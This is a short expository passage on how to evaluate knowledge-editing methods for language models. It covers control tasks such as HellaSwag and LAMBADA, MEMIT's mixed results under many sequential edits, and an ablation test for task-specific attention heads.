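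Unrelated trivia is also a narrow test of damage. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) recommends adding tests from outside fact editing, and used HellaSwag and LAMBADA, in which a model predicts a passage's last word. With large numbers of edits, the method MEMIT was competitive on editing benchmarks and disturbed performance on these control tasks less than other methods did. That ranking may not hold in other conditions, since MEMIT preserved almost no unrelated answers when Yang and colleagues used it to make 1,000 edits in succession.

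General tests like these are good at finding broad damage, such as incoherent text, but can miss a small loss in one skill. To look for the competing task that Nguyen and colleagues' toy model predicts, a researcher could remove the "arithmetic" heads and run the model on the other three tasks in the same study. This would need no new questions.
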